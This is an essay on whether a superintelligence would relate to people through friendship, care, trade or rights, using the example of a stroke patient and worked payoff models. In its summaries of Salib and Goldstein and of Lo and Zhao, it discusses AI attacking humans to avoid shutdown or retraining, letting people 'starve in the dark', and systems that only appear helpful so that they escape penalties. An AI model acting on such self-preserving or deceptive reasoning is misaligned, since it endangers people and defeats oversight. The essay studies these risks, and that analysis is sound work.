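Suppose Walter and Leo have played chess every Thursday for thirty years, and then Walter has a severe stroke. He can still talk a little, but he can't follow a game, and somebody has to feed him. If Leo keeps coming, his visits will be closer to care than to friendship.

| Question | Reciprocal friendship | Care |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps the stronger party helping? | Goodwill that the other returns or, in a friendship of use, the benefit | Concern for the weaker party's good |
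| What if the weaker party has nothing to give? | A friendship of use ends, and a better one may fade | Care continues |
| Who decides what is good for the weaker party? | He does, though his friend may argue | Often the carer, though a good one seeks his agreement |
| May he refuse, complain or leave? | Yes, as freely as his friend may | He may refuse or complain if somebody listens, but often can't leave |
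| What must he contribute? | Goodwill, and something his friend values | A response, if he can make one |
| How does the relationship usually fail? | The stronger party drifts away | The stronger party takes over or wears out |

Leo will probably stop visiting if he came only for the chess, but if he was fond of Walter, he'll bring soup instead. So a good friendship can survive the loss of nearly everything the weaker friend used to give, but it is much harder to start one on those terms. A new neighbour who met Walter after the stroke might look after him, but she wouldn't have thirty years of Thursdays with him to remember. People born under a superintelligence would meet it much as Walter meets the neighbour, already dependent and with no shared past.

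Before the stroke, Leo could tell Walter that he drank too much, and Walter could tell him to mind his own business. Now Walter depends on Leo to feed him. Slaughter (2023), in *Care Is a Relationship*, quotes a remark by Keren Brown Wilson, one of the founders of assisted living, that explains why loving carers so often take over: "We want autonomy for ourselves and safety for those we love." Walter could once have found another chess partner, but if he refuses the soup today, he may go hungry. The republican objection therefore applies to Leo however kind he is, unless someone else checks on Walter.

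Walter doesn't have to give as much when he is cared for as he did in the friendship. That is a great help on days when he can't manage a word, but Leo also showed him some respect when he used to expect a good game from him.

Whether abandonment or interference is worse depends on how much the weaker party can do alone. Walter would suffer more if Leo abandoned him than if Leo fussed over him, but a healthy man has more to fear from a friend who starts managing his life than from one who leaves. So the more people under a superintelligence can still do for themselves, the better the friendship model suits them. If they became enfeebled, they would need care more.

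### When does each motive give out?

An example invented for this report shows how the two motives respond to pressure. Each day a stronger party can help a weaker one at a loss of *c* to itself, and it gets a return worth *b*. It values tomorrow's gains at a fraction δ of today's. If it stops helping, it still gets that day's return but nothing afterwards.

Helping for ever is worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ), and stopping now is worth *b*. A party that wants only the return will therefore keep helping if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to δ*b* ≥ *c*. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the cost *c* is 1. If the return *b* is 2, helping for ever is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2, so the party keeps helping. If *b* is 1, helping for ever is worth 0 and stopping is worth 1, so the party stops.

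A carer gives some weight, *w*, to the benefit *B* that the weaker party receives, and helps if *wB* ≥ *c*. Let *B* be 10 and *w* be 0.2, so that *wB* is 2:

| Cost of helping | Return | Party that wants the return | Carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Helps (1.8 ≥ 1) | Helps (2 ≥ 1) |
| 1 | 1 | Stops (0.9 < 1) | Helps (2 ≥ 1) |
| 1 | 0 | Stops (0 < 1) | Helps (2 ≥ 1) |
| 3 | 2 | Stops (1.8 < 3) | Stops (2 < 3) |
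| 3 | 4 | Helps (3.6 ≥ 3) | Stops (2 < 3) |

Exchange breaks down when the return falls, whereas care fails when helping becomes too great a burden. In the last row, the party that wants the return is the more reliable of the two. A well-paid night nurse, for example, may keep coming long after a fond cousin has found the nights too much.

A superintelligence might need nothing people could offer, which would bring *b* close to zero. It might also be able to feed and house everyone at hardly any cost, so even a very small *w* would be enough. But if it had other uses for the land and energy that people live on, the cost would include the value of those uses, which could be enormous. Balogh's veto was an attempt to solve this problem by making care something that no cost could outweigh.

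The calculation leaves out a good deal, most importantly the goodwill in true friendship. Like a carer, a true friend gives weight to the other person's good, so she has her own *w* and will pass the carer's test if it is large enough. The party who wants only the return is a trader, or a friend for utility in Aristotle's sense. The calculation therefore shows that care can outlast trade, but not that it can outlast friendship.

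The formula also assumes that the carer knows *B*. If she is wrong about what benefits someone, she will keep harming him as long as she can bear the burden, and the formula includes no way for him to tell her she is wrong.

### Friendship at its best

A good friend tells people things they don't want to hear and then leaves the decision to them. If a woman is about to put her savings into a restaurant, her friend may say that the menu is dull and the rent is too high, but if she goes ahead, he still comes to the opening night. An anxious son might hide her chequebook to stop her. A superintelligence that behaved like the friend would be candid about people's mistakes without becoming their guardian.

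Friendship doesn't always require equal giving. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) argues that people who feel that today's AI is their friend are under an illusion. It contrasts Aristotle's insistence on mutual goodwill with two more permissive traditions. On an Epicurean view, a one-sided relationship, such as that between a mentor and a pupil, can be morally valuable because it helps someone flourish. Confucian ethics also treats relationships between parent and child or elder and junior as important, without requiring an equal return. Both traditions allow for great inequality, but they do so by making friendship more like care.

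Aristotle's version is harder to apply to the machine's side of the relationship. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) asks whether people can benefit an AI friend at all. They could always wish it well without giving anything up, but a wish that makes no difference to the AI contributes little, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have a good of its own for people to wish for.

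Friends also choose each other. A nurse looks after a patient who swears at her, even though she would never choose him as a friend. There are a great many people whom almost nobody would befriend, and a superintelligence that helped only its friends might leave them out.

### Rights and trade

People could instead try to give AI systems a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on affection. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes doing this by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Corporations already have these rights, although they aren't human and often have goals that people outside them don't share.

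Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AI that is at least as capable as people and has somewhat different goals. At present its owners may switch it off or retrain it, so it has little to lose by fighting them. Salib and Goldstein describe the danger with illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

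Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be switched off would keep the peace. Such a right burdens humans and doesn't benefit them, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

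Small trades are different because both sides gain from them and a court can enforce each one. An AI might supply a vaccine formula in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

This calculation values gains in the distant future as much as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only for very patient traders. With a δ of 0.9, as in the earlier example, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth just 30 today. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, δ would have to be above 0.9994. The payoffs are only illustrative, and an AI that traded thousands of times a day would barely discount from one trade to the next. Still, the argument works only if trade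 is frequent or very profitable, or if the AI is very patient.

Even then, peace isn't certain. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking first is still the rational choice. Salib and Goldstein therefore think the rights would also help signal that humans intend to cooperate.

### What would people have to sell?

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could have something to offer for much longer than most expect, even if AI became better at every kind of work. They describe a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster but should still hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

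An AI that wanted above all to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its computers for the same reason. It could do the maintenance better than they could, but it would have to divert chips from finding primes. People don't need chips to live, so it could pay them in food or medicine without giving up much.

The result changes if the AI is short of energy, which people do need. It would use less energy by doing the work itself than by keeping workers alive, so it would have a strong incentive, as Salib and Goldstein put it, to "let humans starve in the dark". They add that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to trade with anyone. They think an AI could be very powerful without being all-powerful. That may be true, but human safety would still depend on which resource was scarce.

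Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence about human groups, but no human group has ever been able to do everything better than its neighbours.

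Trade would do little directly for Kittay's daughter Sesha, who has nothing to sell. Other people would have to share their earnings with her. A society that traded successfully with AI might be rich enough to share generously, but it would still need an ethic of care among its own members.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal lets either side say no and take the other to court, which care often doesn't allow. It is less than friendship, though, because it restricts AI systems in ways that may be prudent but that no one would impose on a friend. It would deny them a general right to privacy and any right to copy or improve themselves freely, because these rights would make people less safe.

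### When does dependence make machines helpful?

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on "the lower animals". The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people slaughter most of the cattle they depend on. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated 18 November, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when Butler would be right.

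In the model, AI systems belong to lineages, such as all the copies of one company's model. Each copy either uses some of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of them to make more copies. Occasionally a failure hits a whole lineage at once, and its copies need repair. If people repair the helpful copies first, helping works like insurance. A helpful lineage grows more slowly between failures but is more likely to survive them.

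General gratitude doesn't have this effect. If helpful systems make everyone richer, and people respond by building more AI of every kind, selfish lineages benefit as much as helpful ones without having helped anyone. People have to help the particular systems that helped them.

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each training cycle, *k* the share of its resources that a copy gives up by helping, and *s* the accuracy with which people direct repairs. They repair a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *h* be the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of what humans can do for it. If people offer only repairs, the share of helpful behaviour that lets a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

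*p*/*k* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and never more than one. The formula applies when *s* is above one half. If failures occur in 2 per cent of cycles and helping uses up 10 per cent of a copy's resources, it gives these results:

| Accuracy of human repairs | AI's own repair ability, relative to humans' | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
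| 90% | None | 8% |
| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

Even when a system depends completely on people who never misjudge it, it helps only a fifth of the time, because failures are too rare to justify what it gives up to insure against them. People can get more help by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times. If those rewards make up for what systems give up by helping, lineages that always help have the advantage in the model.

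### How the help stops

Lo and Zhao identify several ways this arrangement can end. A lineage can spend resources on its own repair systems, and once this protects it more than helping people does, the lineage in their model switches abruptly from helping to self-reliance. AI can also become so abundant that human repairs, spread over all the copies, make little difference to any one of them.

People may give up their side of the arrangement too. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, and people who don't check may benefit anyway. If everyone benefits equally, those who check end up worse off than those who don't, and eventually people stop checking.

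Some help may also not be enough. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI makes the human population grow and selfish AI makes it shrink, and that both effects grow as AI becomes more common. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations in only 52 per cent. Humans flourished in one simulation with five early AI failures but declined in another with only one, because the failures slowed the growth of AI while people were still building up their ability to repair it.

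In the model, an AI population that couldn't repair itself at all never drove humans to extinction. As the human population declined, the AIs lost the humans who repaired them and declined too.

Punishment works only within a certain range of severity. In Lo and Zhao's example, people restrict the copying of systems they judge to be selfish, but are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Honest help wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. Selfishness remains advantageous under a milder penalty, while a harsher one favours systems that only look helpful, because they avoid the penalties that honest systems sometimes suffer by mistake.

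Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their systems don't plan, and their model of human population growth is very simple. But the result fits the earlier calculation. The kindness Butler describes depends on the machine getting something in return, and it fades when the machine no longer needs that return. This would probably be true of any superintelligence able to maintain itself.

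The model also raises a problem for those who prefer care. A system that helped people without getting anything in return would still spend resources on helping, and selfish competitors could outgrow it. Kittay argued that carers need support because they take on other people's burdens. Caring machines might need support for a different reason, to keep machines that don't care from displacing them. A single superintelligence would have no such competitors, but people would have nowhere else to turn if its care failed.

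### Care at its best

Care is most valuable to people who have nothing to trade. In *A Worldview of Care & a New Economics*, Garlow and Slaughter (2025) borrow the economist Tim Jackson's example of new parents sitting in a circle, feeding and soothing their babies. Standard economic measures would count this care only if the parents passed their babies to the next person and charged one another for looking after them, even though the exchange would not benefit the babies and would probably make them cry.

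Garlow and Slaughter say that the best care "recognizes dependence while encouraging independence". An old man may not be able to learn anything new, but a carer can still help him have what the surgeon Atul Gawande calls his "best day possible", as the man himself defines it. A superintelligence that cared in this way would feed Walter, teach a child who wanted to learn, and leave alone someone who wanted neither. They wouldn't have to be useful to it, or even likeable, so people with nothing left to sell would have better prospects under its care than through trade.

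The care model, however, depends on a motive that nobody yet knows how to build reliably. This motive is also harder to verify than a trade, where people can see whether the other side has delivered, because how much weight a machine gives to people's good doesn't show until it has a strong reason to neglect them.

### Slaughter on reciprocity and mutuality

Anne-Marie Slaughter, who heads the think tank New America, arranges relationships by how separate the parties are, which leaves room for some that are neither strict exchange nor pure care. In reciprocity, distinct parties with different goals exchange things, which assumes some equality between them. Contract law, for example, restricts agreements between adults and children, and courts may refuse to enforce agreements made under duress. In mutuality, the parties' interests overlap, so the exchange needn't be even. Solidarity adds a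 feeling of unity. Identity is at the far end, where one person treats the other's interests as her own and the idea of exchange no longer makes sense.

A farmer whose land lies beside a river may lend a neighbour his pump in return for the use of a tractor, which is reciprocity. He may do most of the work on their shared embankment because a flood would ruin them both, which is mutuality. He shows solidarity if he helps mend an embankment ten miles away because he thinks of everyone in the valley as his people. When he mends his daughter's embankment, he doesn't think of it as a favour.

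Slaughter places care towards the identity end. This explains why carers don't keep track of who owes what, but a carer who feels no boundary between herself and the other person may mistake her own wishes for theirs. Noddings's mothers who "live for" their children have this problem. Slaughter sees the difficulty and compares a family to living cells, whose membranes both separate and connect them. The comparison is attractive, but it doesn't help a mother decide what to do when she and her son disagree.

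Mutuality might be easier than care to achieve with a superintelligence, because it requires only a shared interest. If both sides wanted to prevent a nuclear war, for instance, the machine could do nearly all the work without feeling cheated. But mutuality lasts only as long as the interest is shared, and a machine that moved its computers somewhere safe would have less reason to worry about the war.

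In her talk *Self-Actualisation & Care* at the Civic AI conference, Slaughter (2026) applied similar ideas to AI. She suggested that people and machines could shape each other as a gardener and a garden do, and praised the landscape designer Capability Brown for letting the garden be itself. Brown is an awkward example, since he dammed a river at Blenheim to make a lake. Although a garden influences its gardener, the gardener alone decides whether to keep it.

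### Care within rights

In a decent hospital, a patient can refuse an operation, ask for another doctor and complain to a regulator, and his nurse can still be fond of him. These rights protect him on days when she isn't. Her fondness also leads her to do things that no regulator could order, such as joking with him before the anaesthetic.

A right can make up for a shortage of care without replacing it. In the earlier example, the carer stopped when the burden of helping rose to 3, because she valued the benefit at only 2. Suppose a court would fine her 1.5 for neglect. She would then go on helping, because helping would leave her 1 worse off and neglect 1.5. Real motives may not add up so neatly, since a carer who feels watched may come to care less.

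Rights against an AI are enforceable only if somebody can penalize it, for example with a fine. A community could enforce rights against Tang and Green's local systems because it could switch them off. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could punish it for fraud or violence as they punish a company. People who want enforceable rights against AI may therefore have to give it some rights too, such as property rights.

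None of this would restrain a superintelligence that no court could control. People would have rights only if the machine chose to respect them or its makers had built it to do so. Such rights would still be worth having, because a carer who accepts that people may refuse her help is better than one who doesn't. But they would no longer be a check on the machine's care, because they would be part of it.

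### Friendship within care

Care doesn't have to come with a parent's authority. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* observes that parents combine care with hierarchy, while best friends typically care for each other without it. A carer can treat someone who depends on her completely as an equal in some ways, as a friend would.

Leo could do this for Walter. He feeds Walter soup every Thursday, even after they have quarrelled, and still asks for Walter's advice about his own difficult son. The advice is slow to come but often good, and Leo sincerely wants it, though he would feed Walter without it.

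A superintelligence might treat people in much the same way. It would meet their needs whatever they gave back, speak to them candidly, and take an interest in whatever they did have to offer. Whether people can benefit a machine would matter less, since they would be cared for either way.

This combination is hardest to maintain when a friend and a carer would do different things. Suppose Walter says one day that he no longer wants to eat. A friend might respect his decision, while a carer might wonder whether the stroke had affected his judgment and keep offering him food. It would help Leo if Walter had written down, while he was well, what he wanted in such a case and whom he trusted to interpret it. People could try something similar with AI by settling, while they can still insist on it, which decisions will always be theirs. Walter's instructions would work because a doctor or a judge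 could make Leo follow them. Humanity would need a similar means of enforcement, or else have to rely on the superintelligence to keep its word.
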